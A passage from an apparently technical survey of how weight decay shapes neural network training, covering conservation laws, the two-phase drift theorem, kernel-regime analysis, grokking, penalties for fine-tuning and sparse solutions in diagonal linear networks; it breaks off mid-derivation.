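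They also count the conservation laws and find that shallow linear and ReLU networks have none beyond those already known. A residual block (one whose input is added back to its output) has the same laws as the block without that shortcut. For a simplified version of the optimiser Adam, a numerical search on two-layer linear networks found no laws except when each layer is a single number, x or y, in which case |x| − |y| stays constant. The balance results therefore apply to gradient flow, and we can't assume they hold for networks trained with Adam.

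In a linear network with two weight matrices, the conserved quantity is itself a matrix. *λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a short proof. If the loss depends only on the product W₂W₁, and G is its gradient with respect to that product, the unpenalised flow is

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG, dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ

Substituting these into the derivatives of W₂ᵀW₂ and W₁W₁ᵀ gives the same expression for both, so the imbalance between the layers, W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, stays constant. With decay, it shrinks as e^(−2λt). *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) credits Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) with the lemma that the imbalance vanishes exponentially fast. When the imbalance is zero, the layers are balanced. The two matrices then have the same non-zero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its main axes), so neither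 layer contributes more than the other to the size of the product.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves the same decay law for tensor networks, in which arrays of parameters connect in an arbitrary pattern. If the pattern is a tree, as in a chain of layers, the balanced settings are exactly those with the smallest norm among all settings that compute the same function. If the pattern contains loops, it may still be possible to reduce a balanced network's norm without changing the function it computes.

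In the product model, the single law determines the whole path because the hyperbola has one dimension. In a larger network, the solution manifold usually has far more dimensions than there are laws, so the laws describe only part of the drift. Motion along a symmetry never changes a prediction, so any improvement on test data must come from the rest of the drift, for which no general formula exists.

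### The two-phase theorem

Boursier and colleagues describe the whole drift in the limit of small λ without using symmetries. Their theorem relies on two assumptions about the unpenalised loss L.

The first is that the unpenalised flow from the chosen starting point stays bounded and that L is smooth, meaning that it has three continuous derivatives and the third is locally Lipschitz. L must also satisfy a technical condition that excludes functions with endless oscillations but allows polynomials, exponentials and logarithms. Under these requirements, the flow converges to a stationary point.

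The second assumption concerns the connected set M of stationary points that contains this limit. M must be a smooth manifold, and the loss must curve upwards in all directions that leave M. This means that at every point of M, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of L) has eigenvalue zero exactly in the directions tangent to M, and its other eigenvalues are all at least some constant μ > 0. Every point of M is then a local minimum that attracts nearby paths. The loss on M need not be zero, although for an overparameterised model it usually is. The product model satisfies both assumptions with μ = 2, since x² + y² is never below 2 on the hyperbola.

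In the fast phase, decay has had too little time to matter. It adds a velocity of at most λR, where R bounds the length of the weight vector, and the loss can amplify an existing gap between the two flows at a rate of at most c, where c bounds how fast the gradient changes. At time t, the paths with and without decay therefore differ by at most

λRt·e^(ct)

For any fixed t, this bound goes to zero with λ. It remains small up to a time of order ln(1/λ), which is long enough for the unpenalised flow to come close to its limit. The slow drift takes a time of order 1/λ, so the fraction of training spent in the transition between the phases goes to zero with λ. For λ = 10⁻⁴, ln(1/λ) is about 9, while 1/λ is 10,000.

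To follow the slow phase, Boursier and colleagues measure time in units of 1/λ. With τ = λt, the flow becomes

dθ/dτ = −θ − (1/λ)∇L(θ)

Decay now acts at an ordinary speed, and the loss acts with a force that grows without limit as λ goes to zero. Whenever decay moves the weights off M, the loss returns them almost at once. Only the part of the decay that points along M has a lasting effect, so the limiting motion is

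dθ/dτ = −P(θ)θ

where P(θ) projects onto the tangent space of M at θ. The motion starts at the point where the unpenalised flow would have stopped. Boursier and colleagues prove that, as λ → 0, the true path converges uniformly to this one on any interval of τ from a positive start to a finite end. The interval has to exclude τ = 0 because the entire fast phase collapses into that instant.

At (2, 0.5) in the product model, decay pulls in the direction (−2, −0.5). The hyperbola's tangent there is along (2, −0.5), and projecting the pull onto it leaves (−1.76, 0.44), so the first weight falls and the second rises, as in the table. In a linear model P is constant, and the same equation reduces to straight-line shrinkage of the orthogonal component. On the hyperbola P has to be updated continually, because holding it fixed at its value at (2, 0.5) would move the weights along the tangent line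 to (0.24, 0.94), where the product is only 0.22. Kim's extension to nonlinear networks fixes its projections at one reference point in this way, so Kim claims only that it holds locally.

The proof has to deal with the term ∇L/λ, in which a gradient close to zero is divided by a number close to zero. Boursier and colleagues do this with a map Φ that sends each point near M to the limit of the unpenalised flow started there. Moving along the unpenalised flow doesn't change where it ends, so Φ has zero derivative in the direction of ∇L. By the chain rule, along the path with decay,

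dΦ(θ)/dτ = −DΦ(θ)θ

where DΦ is the matrix of first derivatives of Φ. The troublesome term has dropped out exactly. On M itself, Φ leaves every point where it is and DΦ equals the projection P, a fact that Boursier and colleagues take from Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*. As λ goes to zero, the path hugs M ever more closely, so θ and Φ(θ) come together, and both follow the projected flow.

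In the product model, Φ sends (x, y) to the point on the hyperbola with the same value of x² − y², so tracking Φ amounts to tracking this conserved quantity. In general, the endpoint of the unpenalised flow can be used in the same way as a conserved quantity, without finding a formula for one.

### Where the drift ends

The projected flow reduces the norm as fast as possible while staying on M. It slows to a stop where θ is perpendicular to M, because −θ then has no component along M. These points are the stationary points of the norm on M, which include all its local minima as well as saddles and maxima.

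Convergence to the projected flow holds only for finite τ, so it does not determine where the true flow ends at a fixed small λ. Two further propositions address this. Proposition 3 shows that, along a sequence of λ values going to zero, the endpoints of the penalised flow can accumulate only at stationary points of the norm on M. This is because ∇L = −λθ at an endpoint, and ∇L is almost normal to M near the manifold, so θ is normal to M in the limit.

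Under the extra condition that the projected flow converges to a strict local minimum of the norm on M, Proposition 4 shows that the endpoint of the true flow converges to that same point as λ → 0. Because the minimum is strict, the penalised loss on a small sphere around it exceeds its value at the centre by at least a fixed multiple of λ. The penalised loss never rises along the flow, so a path that has settled well inside the sphere cannot leave it.

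Neither proposition guarantees convergence to the minimum-norm solution. For example, if a model outputs x²/9 + (y − ½)² and has the single target 1, its interpolating solutions form an ellipse, which satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The closest point to the origin is (0, −0.5), with a norm of 0.5, but (0, 1.5) is also a strict local minimum of the norm along the ellipse. A drift that starts on the ellipse at any height above y = 0.5625 ends at (0, 1.5), with three times the smallest possible norm. Weight decay acts locally, so it cannot move the parameters around the long ends of the ellipse, which would require the norm to increase first. This problem cannot arise on a flat solution set, where the norm has only one stationary point.

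A 2023 theorem by Lyu and colleagues also connects small decay with stationary points of the norm. According to Boursier and colleagues, it applies only to networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor, and it allows the initial weights to grow as λ shrinks. It shows that training comes near such points at some late time but doesn't describe the drift in between or what happens afterwards. The newer theorem describes both, for any starting point that meets its assumptions. Neither result gives a rate at which real training approaches the limit, so how small λ must be in a particular network has to be found by experiment.

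### Why the loss leaves the drift alone

Musat reaches the same conclusion for squared error only, by directly analysing the loss gradient near the zero-loss set. The proof first shows that training stays near the set. At an interpolating solution θ(0), the penalised loss equals (λ/2)‖θ(0)‖². It never increases during training, so the training loss never exceeds this initial value. For any chosen distance, a small enough λ therefore keeps the path within that distance of the set throughout training.

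The second step concerns the direction of the gradient. Musat calls a direction available at a solution if some smooth path of zero-loss solutions leaves in that direction. Let δ be the distance from θ to the nearest solution, and let v be any direction available there. In a bounded region without singular points, and for small enough δ,

|v·∇L(θ)| / (‖v‖‖∇L(θ)‖) < Cδ

for some constant C. The left side is the size of the cosine of the angle between v and the gradient, so the gradient becomes perpendicular to every available direction as θ approaches the set. The proof expands the gradient around the nearest solution. The leading term is the Hessian times the displacement, and it has no component along v, because the Hessian is zero in available directions. What remains is of order δ², while the gradient itself is of order δ.

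Musat concludes that learning after the fit "will be driven entirely by weight decay". This is true in the limit λ → 0, but the two steps do not quite prove it. The bound on the training loss shows only that the path stays within a distance of order √λ from the set. At that distance the gradient has size of order √λ, and up to a fraction √λ of it could point along the set. That component would be of order λ, as large as the weight decay term. In fact the path stays within a distance of order λ, because the gradient grows in proportion to distance and only has to balance a weight decay term of order λ. The gradient's component along the set is then of order λ². Over the time 1/λ that the drift takes, it produces a displacement of order λ, which vanishes in the limit. Boursier and colleagues do not need this estimate, because the gradient term cancels exactly in the equation for Φ.

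### Testing the assumptions

The assumption that the zero-loss solutions form a suitable manifold is easy to justify at typical points. Li and colleagues note that it holds if the gradients of the n training predictions are linearly independent at every interpolating solution. It can fail at singular points, where the gradients are linearly dependent and the set of solutions may cross itself or form a corner.

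The product model has such a point if its target is 0 instead of 1. The zero-loss set, xy = 0, then consists of the two axes, which cross at the origin. The norm decreases towards the origin along both axes, so decay moves every solution towards the only singular point. Musat argues that singular points are not a concern because they form a set of measure zero, which a training run has no chance of hitting. That argument holds for the fast phase from a random start, but not for the drift.

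Boursier and colleagues recognise this difficulty. In models biased towards sparse or low-rank solutions, the points of smallest norm can be the singular ones. Their theorem still describes the drift while it stays in a region without singular points, but the propositions about endpoints no longer apply. In the product model with target 0, a drift along the x-axis from x = 2 follows x = 2e^(−λt), and the loss curvature that keeps it on the axis is x². With λ = 0.01, this curvature has fallen to the size of λ by t ≈ 300, and the separation into fast and slow motion breaks down. The flow still continues to the origin, and their matrix-completion runs also drift to the expected low-rank solution. The problem seems to be more with the proof than with the behaviour of the flow, though two-parameter models and a few simulations are not enough to establish this for networks in general.

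The assumption that the unpenalised flow reaches a local minimum also needs checking. Boursier and colleagues cite theorems that gradient methods avoid saddle points from almost every starting point, provided each saddle has a direction of downward curvature. Deep linear networks have saddles with no such direction. For example, the loss (xyz − 1)²/2 has a saddle at the origin, where all its second derivatives vanish.

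"Almost every start" also excludes some starts that theorists like to use. In *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025) study linear networks with four square layers that begin exactly balanced. For real-valued weights and a target matrix whose singular values are all equal, the flow fails to reach zero loss with probability at least one half. The same can happen in the product model. Its balanced starts lie on the lines y = x and y = −x, and from the second line the flow runs into the saddle at the origin, where the output is 0 and the loss is ½. If the start is at all unbalanced, the unpenalised flow avoids the saddle, so ordinary random initialisation avoids the problem in this model.

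ReLU networks violate the smoothness assumption. The loss has a kink wherever a unit switches on or off for some training example, and the solution set can have a corner there. Musat again argues that these points can be ignored because they have measure zero, but they form surfaces that divide the parameter space, and a training path can cross them routinely. In a demonstration, a one-layer model still learned to add with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. Boursier and colleagues also saw two clear phases when they trained a ReLU network. The balance laws are better justified for ReLU networks, because they require only that scaling a unit's input scales its output, and they hold everywhere except on the kinks.

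The theorem fails more seriously when the loss has no minimum at finite weights. Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which approaches zero as the correct scores grow but never reaches it. On data that the network can separate perfectly, the unpenalised weights grow without bound, so there is no manifold at a finite distance to drift along. For the loss ln(1 + e^(−xy)), the imbalance x² − y² still decays as e^(−2λt), but the flow from a positive start ends where xy = ln(1/λ − 1). This value is 4.6 for λ = 0.01 and 9.2 for λ = 0.0001, and it goes to infinity as λ goes to zero, so the limit that the two-phase theorem relies on doesn't exist.

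### Drift caused by gradient noise

Gradient noise can also cause slow motion along a solution manifold. Li and colleagues study stochastic gradient descent without weight decay, in the limit of small step size η, and find that random errors in the gradient produce a drift over about 1/η² steps. The drift caused by weight decay takes about 1/(ηλ) steps. With label noise, where each step adds a fresh random error of ±δ to the target, the weights drift in the direction along the manifold that most rapidly lowers the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues). Other kinds of noise produce different drifts, and noise of equal strength in all directions also makes the weights wander randomly along the manifold.

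In the product model with target 1, the trace on the hyperbola is x² + y², the squared norm, so label noise and weight decay drive the weights along the same path. One step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance x² − y² by exactly 1 − η²e², where e is the error at that step, including any label noise. Without label noise, e goes to zero as the model fits, and the imbalance stops changing. With label noise, e² averages about δ² for small steps, so the imbalance shrinks by a fraction η²δ² per step, compared with 2ηλ under weight decay. Label noise therefore acts like weight decay of strength λ = ηδ²/2. With η = 0.02 and δ = 1, λ = 0.01, and either method needs about 2,500 steps to shrink the imbalance by a factor of about 2.72.

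Whether label noise acts like weight decay depends on the model. In linear regression the Hessian is the same everywhere, so label noise causes no systematic drift, while weight decay still removes the component of the weights orthogonal to the data. Unlike label noise, ordinary batch noise disappears once the model fits every example exactly.

Boursier and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this holds for gradient flow but not for noisy training. They consider a linear model with d coefficients of the form u² − v², where the true coefficient vector has only κ non-zero entries. With n training examples, gradient descent without noise in the kernel regime has an expected error of at least (1 − n/d) times the squared length of the true vector, however long it runs. Adding label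 noise leads gradient descent to the true vector from almost any start, including one in the kernel regime, given on the order of κ ln d examples.

The proof is also relevant to the open problem of singular endpoints. When every input feature is +1 or −1, the trace in this model is four times the squared norm, so the drift that Li and colleagues analyse is the slow drift of weight decay at a different speed. They prove that this drift converges to the minimum-norm solution from any interpolating solution with no zero coordinates, even though the minimum-norm solution typically has many zero coordinates and lies outside the smooth part of the manifold. It remains to show that the flow with a small fixed λ ends near the same point as this projected flow, which Boursier and colleagues' Proposition 4 does not establish when the endpoint is singular.

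## Very wide networks and the kernel approximation

In a very wide network, training without weight decay moves each weight so little that the network behaves almost exactly like a model that is linear in its weights, so the results for linear regression carry over. Weight decay eventually breaks this approximation because, over a time of order 1/λ, it can move every weight far from its initial value, however wide the network is.

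### The neural tangent kernel

The gradient ∇f(θ; x) lists how strongly each parameter affects the output for the input x. The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, compares two inputs through these gradients:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(θ; x)·∇f(θ; x′)

If K(x, x′) is large, a training step that raises the output for x′ also raises the output for x. With half the average squared error as the loss, the chain rule turns the unpenalised flow of the parameters into a flow of the outputs:

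df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

This holds for any differentiable network. K(x, x′) is fixed at x·x′ in a linear model, but in a network it depends on θ and so can change during training. The kernel regime is training in which this change is negligible.

Width produces this regime through a simple count. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼ φ(wⱼ·x)

where φ is the activation function and all the weights start as independent random numbers of size about 1. Each weight has a gradient of order 1/√m. If every weight moves by about 1/√m in a useful direction, each unit changes the output by about 1/m, and together the m units change it by about 1, which is enough to fit the data. With 10,000 units, each weight needs to move by only about one per cent of its typical size. In the limit of infinite width, K keeps its initial value and training is linear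 regression on the fixed features ∇f(θ(0); x).

The result depends on the factor 1/√m in front of the sum. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the alternative of dividing the output by m. Each weight then has a gradient of order 1/m and has to move by order 1 before the network fits anything. The hidden units come to respond to different patterns than they did at initialisation, so the network is in the feature-learning regime even at infinite width.

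Fixed features can seriously hurt a network's performance. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) recounts an experiment by Yang and Hu on word embeddings, the vectors a network uses to represent words. Embeddings from the infinite-width kernel limit were useless for solving word analogies because they stay at their random initial values.

### How decay shrinks the kernel

In *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020) added weight decay to the infinite-width theory. They considered homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by α > 0 multiplies the output by α^k. One example is a ReLU network with k layers of weights and no biases.

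Differentiating f(αθ; x) = α^k f(θ; x) with respect to α at α = 1 gives θ·∇f = kf. Decay moves the parameters at velocity −λθ, so it changes the output at the rate −λθ·∇f = −kλf. The gradient ∇f scales as α^(k−1) and the kernel, a product of two gradients, as α^(2(k−1)). By the same argument, decay changes the kernel at the rate −2(k−1)λK. The loss also changes the kernel, but by an amount that vanishes at infinite width. This leaves

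df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) − kλf(x)

Kₜ = e^(−2(k−1)λt) K₀

The proof assumes a conjecture about the size of certain averages in wide networks. Earlier work proved the conjecture for polynomial activations and checked it numerically for common activations.

For k = 1 the kernel is constant and the equations reduce to ridge regression. For k of 2 or more, the network gradually loses its ability to respond to errors. Suppose the vector of targets is an eigenvector of the matrix with entries K₀(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n, with eigenvalue γ. If k = 2, γ = 1 and λ = 0.01, an output that starts at zero reaches 98 per cent of its target by t = 10, then falls to 88 per cent at t = 100, 58 per cent at t = 200 and 6 per cent at t = 400. A linear model with the same initial kernel would reach 99 per cent and stay there.

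Patterns with γ close to λ take a time of order 1/λ to learn, and the kernel shrinks noticeably over the same timescale. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari therefore expect the training loss to reach its minimum at a time of order 1/λ and then rise.

### What happens at finite width

Real networks do not decay to zero in this way if λ is small. A two-layer linear network with a single training example, 1 → 1, shows where the infinite-width equations stop applying. Its output is (1/√m) Σⱼ vⱼwⱼ, and Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari's fixed-point calculation implies that it can come to rest at a non-zero output only if

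f = 1 − λ√m

With 10,000 units, the output is 90 per cent of the target when λ = 0.001 and falls to zero when λ = 0.01 or more. With a single unit, the formula gives 1 − λ, the same result as for the product of two parameters. The collapse therefore results from letting the number of units, m, go to infinity while holding λ fixed.

If λ is well below 1/√m, the kernel in this example starts near 2 and can fall only to about 2/√m, because a smaller kernel would need weights too small to fit the target. It decays as e^(−2λt), so it reaches that minimum at about t = ln(m)/(4λ). The infinite-width equations describe training until about then. After that, the weights are so small that further fitting has to change their directions, and the network is learning features.

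*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) describes this later stage for homogeneous networks of finite width. While the kernel is still roughly constant, decay holds the output below its target. Along a pattern with eigenvalue γ, the fraction of the target left unfitted is kλ/(γ + kλ). For k = 2 and λ = 0.01, this is 2 per cent when γ = 1 but 67 per cent when γ = 0.01, so the largest relative errors remain in the patterns that the current features represent worst. At finite width, these errors also change the kernel and can strengthen it along those patterns, while decay weakens it everywhere.

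The product xy with target 1 is an exact instance. Its kernel is x² + y², which follows

dK/dt = 4(1 − xy)xy − 2λK

The first term is positive as long as weight decay keeps xy slightly below 1. With λ = 0.01, the two terms balance at K = 1.98, whereas the kernel vanishes in the infinite-width theory. For larger networks, Pracher and colleagues reduce the dynamics to a single pattern and assume that the remaining error strengthens the kernel along that pattern. Homogeneity does not guarantee this, so their theory explains how feature learning can occur after the network fits the data but does not prove that it always will.

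### Time to best accuracy

Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari began from measurements on ordinary finite networks. They trained a fully connected network on 512 handwritten digits, and convolutional networks and a wide residual network on small colour photographs, over six orders of magnitude of ηλ. The number of steps to the best test accuracy was close to

k_best ≈ c/(ηλ)

for stochastic gradient descent without momentum, where c depends on the data and the network. With a fixed number of steps, some intermediate λ gave the best accuracy. When they let the number of steps grow as 1/λ, accuracy improved as λ fell and then levelled off. A small positive λ often did better than none at all. The residual network without decay remained less accurate even though it trained for longer than the runs with the weakest decay.

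In one practical test of the relation, they trained the residual network for two epochs (passes through the data) at λ = 0.01, saw where accuracy peaked, and used c to predict the best λ for longer runs. The predicted values gave accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of those from tuning. The prediction was less accurate with a step-size schedule. For 200 epochs, the predicted λ of 0.0001 gave an accuracy of 96.0 per cent, compared with 96.7 per cent at the tuned value of 0.0005.

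It failed for two networks that Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari considered insufficiently overparameterised. One was a fully connected network only 64 units wide. Once λ fell below a certain value, reducing it further no longer increased the time the network took to reach its best accuracy, and that accuracy got worse. The other was a standard residual network trained on the large ImageNet dataset, where longer training could not make up for a smaller λ.

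These measurements are better evidence for the time scale than for its cause. Linear regression has the same 1/(ηλ) scale even though its kernel never changes, so Pracher and colleagues warn that this timing cannot distinguish feature learning from training with fixed features. The infinite-width equations also predict a rise in training loss, but this need not lower test accuracy, because shrinking all of a classifier's scores by the same factor leaves its answers unchanged. The closest direct check trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 units on 200 digits, with λ = 0.002. The training loss followed the theory past its minimum but later departed from it because the network's outputs did not decay to zero.

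### From a kernel solution to a low-norm one

Large initial weights also produce the kernel regime, even in a network of fixed width. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) contains the first proof that, with large initial weights and small weight decay, training reaches a kernel solution early on and later moves towards a low-norm one.

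They start gradient flow from αθ̄, where θ̄ is a fixed vector and α is large. The change takes place around

t = (1/λ) ln α

For regression, they prove that at any fixed fraction of the time (1/λ) ln α, the network's predictions approach those of the minimum-norm interpolating solution of the linear model with features ∇f(θ̄; x). For any c > 0, at some times between (1/λ) ln α and (1 + c)(1/λ) ln α, the weights approach points that satisfy the first-order conditions for the smallest norm among all interpolating solutions. With α = 100 and λ = 10⁻⁴, the change comes at about t = 46,000, and doubling α would delay it by about 7,000.

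The early phase differs from the usual kernel regime because the weights shrink substantially. Lyu and colleagues show that they stay close to αe^(−λt)θ̄, so that their length changes but their direction hardly does. Write r = αe^(−λt) for the current scale. If the network is homogeneous of degree k and its output at θ̄ is zero, then

f(θ; x) ≈ r^k ∇f(θ̄; x)·(θ/r − θ̄)

While the weight norm r is large, the factor r^k multiplying the network's output lets a tiny change in the weights' direction fit the data. Shrinking the weights multiplies the whole kernel by a single number. This does not change the kernel's interpolating solution, so the predictions stay the same as the norm falls. When r falls to about 1, at t = (1/λ) ln α, fitting the data requires a substantial change of direction, and the linear approximation fails.

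The proof has several conditions:

- The network is homogeneous, and its output is a twice continuously differentiable function of the parameters, which excludes ReLU networks.
- Its output is zero for every input at the start.
- The gradients ∇f(θ̄; xᵢ) for the training examples are linearly independent.
- λ shrinks as a fixed power of 1/α.

Lyu and colleagues do not prove in general that the late solution has the smallest possible norm, since a curved set can contain other points that satisfy the same first-order conditions. They describe the transition as provably sharp, but this is relative to the wait before it, in the limit of large α. The wait lasts about (ln α)/λ. At α = 100, ln α is 4.6, so a change that lasts 1/λ is more than a fifth as long as the wait.

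Their regression example is matrix completion, in which a model fills in the missing entries of a matrix that has a simple structure. They prove that the kernel solution puts zero in every missing entry. In an experiment on a 97-by-97 multiplication table with five per cent of the entries visible, α = 10, λ = 10⁻⁴ and η = 0.1, the training loss reached its minimum in about ten steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. The formula gives 230,000 steps, roughly the right scale. A separate theorem shows that, from a slightly perturbed start, the flow eventually recovers the matrix approximately if enough entries are visible, but the theorem gives no upper limit on how long this takes.

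This may be why Xu and colleagues, whose proof covers linear models, still list an end-to-end proof of grokking through a move from the kernel regime to feature learning as an open problem. In their ridge-regression setting, the test loss improves because weight decay removes a random initial function. Lyu and colleagues' networks start with an output of zero and have no such function, so any improvement has to come from leaving the kernel solution.

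### Two centres for the penalty

Ordinary weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, whereas an anchored penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ(0)‖², pulls them towards their initial values. In *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, Whittle and colleagues ask which penalty preserves the solution of unpenalised gradient flow as λ goes to zero.

In the kernel regime the anchored penalty does. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the n training predictions. If J is constant, every step of the unpenalised flow is a combination of its rows, so the total displacement from θ(0) to the endpoint θ* is one too. Any other interpolating solution has the form θ* + w, where w is perpendicular to all the rows. By Pythagoras,

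‖θ* + w − θ(0)‖² = ‖θ* − θ(0)‖² + ‖w‖²

which is smallest at w = 0. Ordinary decay minimises ‖θ* + w‖² instead, and so removes the part of the initial weights that lies perpendicular to the rows.

In the feature-learning regime, J changes along the path. The displacement θ* − θ(0) is then a sum of steps from different subspaces, and part of it generally lies in directions that leave the training predictions at θ* unchanged. Both penalties can shrink that part without raising the loss, so the parameters slowly drift away from θ* however small λ is.

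In the product model, for example, unpenalised flow from (2, 0) ends at (2.06, 0.49). A vanishing anchored penalty moves this endpoint by 0.05, to (2.11, 0.47). Vanishing ordinary decay moves it by 1.18, to (1, 1), which is more than twenty times as far.

According to the theorem, the anchored limit always differs from θ*, but the proof shows this only "generically", meaning outside special cases. The product model has such cases. For example, unpenalised flow from (0.5, 0.5) runs in a straight line to (1, 1), which is both the solution closest to the start and the one with the smallest norm, so neither penalty changes the endpoint. The theorem also assumes smooth activations and a matrix J whose singular values stay between two positive bounds near the solutions. Whittle and colleagues checked the second assumption on networks with 64 to 16,384 units per layer, using 16 training examples,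 and found no sign that it failed.

In general, no other quadratic penalty fixed in advance avoids the problem, because it would have to account for a J that training has not yet reached. Penalising only the training predictions does not help either, because these are the same for all interpolating solutions.

### Measuring distance along the path

To fix this, Whittle and colleagues measure distance in a way that follows the curvature. Near θ*, the points from which unpenalised flow ends at θ* form a surface with n dimensions, one for each training prediction. Their penalty, geodesic ridge, has two parts. The first is the squared length of the shortest path within this surface from θ(0) to the point on the surface that has the same training predictions as θ. The second is the squared distance from that point to θ, measured along the set of parameters that share those predictions.

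Among the interpolating solutions near θ*, only θ* makes the second part zero, so the penalty selects θ* as λ goes to zero. In the kernel regime, the surface is flat and the two parts add up to ‖θ − θ(0)‖². In the product model started at (2, 0), the surface is the curve x² − y² = 4 and the first part is the squared distance along this curve.

Finding shortest routes is impractical in a large network. Arc ridge replaces the route with the one that training actually took. If s is the length of the training path so far, the penalty is (λ/2)s², and the program only has to store one running total. The path grows fastest when the parameters keep moving in their current direction, so the penalty's gradient points along the motion, opposite to the gradient of the loss. Under gradient flow, the combined gradient is

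(1 − λs/‖∇L‖)∇L

The parameters therefore follow exactly the same path as they would without the penalty, but more slowly, and stop when λs = ‖∇L‖. Arc ridge is thus a form of early stopping whose stopping rule needs no validation data once λ is set. Whittle and colleagues also recommend it as the safest choice when the geodesic distance is unknown, but that argument is weak. They know only that the geodesic distance lies between the straight-line distance and the path length, and they penalise the path length, which is the upper bound.

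### The transfer experiments

Whittle and colleagues compared ordinary decay, the anchored penalty and arc ridge on two pretrained networks, replacing the final layer of each and then training all the weights. They trained ResNet18, an image network, to estimate people's ages from the UTKFace photographs, and DistilBERT, a language network, to predict the scores of Yelp reviews. They tested each penalty at a range of strengths, using three random seeds for the faces and two for the reviews. All the penalised runs also used early stopping on validation data.

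With strong penalties, test error rose sharply under ordinary decay and the anchored penalty but only mildly under arc ridge. With weak penalties, the three methods performed about equally well. Whittle and colleagues attribute the first result to drift that destroys what the network learned in pretraining, and the second to early stopping, which ends training before the drift matters.

The results fit this explanation but give it little support. The theorem is about small λ, where the experiments showed no difference. A large λ also prevents a network from fitting its new task, and the same λ may not be equally strong in all three penalties. The anchored penalty is especially hard to explain this way, because a very strong pull towards the initial weights preserves the pretrained features almost perfectly. A high error at that extreme therefore suggests that the network learned too little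 of the new task, not that it lost its pretrained features.

### Whether the drift helps

Researchers disagree about the value of this drift mainly because they consider different initial weights. Boursier and colleagues consider large random weights, from which the early kernel solution often generalises poorly, and regard the later fall in norm as a move towards a better solution. Whittle and colleagues consider pretrained networks, whose initial weights already contain useful features. They accept that the drift is "not always a bad thing in practice" and name grokking as a case where it helps.

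Lyu and colleagues produced both a late rise and a late fall in test accuracy with one type of model, a linear classifier whose coefficients are differences of squared parameters. In the first task, the correct answer depended on 3 of 100,000 inputs. Test accuracy rose to 100 per cent long after the classifier had fitted its 256 training examples. In the second task, many inputs each contributed a little, and a wide gap separated the two classes. The classifier reached 100 per cent test accuracy early, but with further training it fell to nearly 50 per cent, no better than guessing. They call this decline "misgrokking". Further training moves the classifier towards a solution with a few large coefficients, which suits only the first task.

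This is the clearest evidence that the late phase can do harm, but the harm comes from a mismatch between the low-norm solution and the task, and no pretraining is involved. For pretrained networks, Whittle and colleagues cite work from 2022 which found that fine-tuning can distort pretrained features, but that work is about fine-tuning in general, not weight decay specifically. The view that the late phase helps has stronger support, from the matrix-completion results and the sparse classifier, but mostly in small models whose correct answers have the kind of structure that a low norm favours. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari found that decay benefits realistic image classifiers, but they did not show that this drift causes the benefit.

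Delayed generalisation may not require weight decay. In the model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), it can persist without decay, and the strength of regularisation determines whether a given test error is attainable. Lyu and colleagues also found that a ReLU network trained on modular addition without decay eventually generalised, but gradually rather than suddenly.

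## Diagonal linear networks and sparse solutions

A diagonal linear network is a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of two trained parameters:

f(θ; x) = Σᵢ mᵢwᵢxᵢ

In a diagonal linear network, the coefficient of input i is the product bᵢ = mᵢwᵢ. The network represents the same functions as linear regression but trains differently. Weight decay biases training towards solutions with few non-zero coefficients, and part of this bias remains after the decay is switched off.

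### From squares to absolute values

For a single coefficient b = mw,

m² + w² = (|m| − |w|)² + 2|b| ≥ 2|b|

with equality when |m| = |w|. The smallest penalty that can produce b is therefore λ|b|. Minimising the penalised loss over the parameters is the same as minimising L + λΣ|bᵢ| over the coefficients, a method that statisticians call the lasso. The pull of an absolute value does not weaken near zero, so the lasso sets many coefficients exactly to zero, which ridge regression doesn't do.

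When each coefficient b is a product of K factors, the smallest weight-decay penalty for a given b is (λK/2)|b|^(2/K). For K above 2, the exponent is below one, so the penalty favours sparse solutions more strongly than at K = 2, but it is no longer convex and the penalised loss can have many local minima. In *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace this use of products with weight decay to papers by Grandvalet in 1998 and Hoff in 2017.

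In an experiment by Boursier and colleagues, a diagonal network learned a function of one variable from 12 examples. It had 61 sine, cosine and constant features, and the true function used three of them. With λ = 10⁻⁴, the training loss was close to zero by t = 100, but the predictions between the examples were poor. By t = 100,000, after the slow drift, the network had reached the interpolating solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, and the test loss was close to zero.

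### Mirror flow

The lasso describes the endpoint when decay stays on for good. To follow the path, let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to b. Without decay the two parameters follow dm/dt = −gw and dw/dt = −gm, so

db/dt = −(m² + w²)g

In linear regression a coefficient always responds to its gradient at the same rate. Here the rate depends on the parameters. Since the flow conserves m² − w², write s for its absolute value. Then (m² + w²)² = s² + 4b², and

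db/dt = −√(s² + 4b²) g

Large coefficients respond quickly and small ones slowly. A mirror flow is a flow of this kind that becomes simple in another coordinate. Choose a function R whose second derivative is 1/√(s² + 4b²). By the chain rule,

dR′(b)/dt = −g

so R′(b) responds to the gradient at a constant rate even though b doesn't. The function R is the potential of the flow, and the inverse of its second derivative is what *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) calls the mobility. Integrating twice gives

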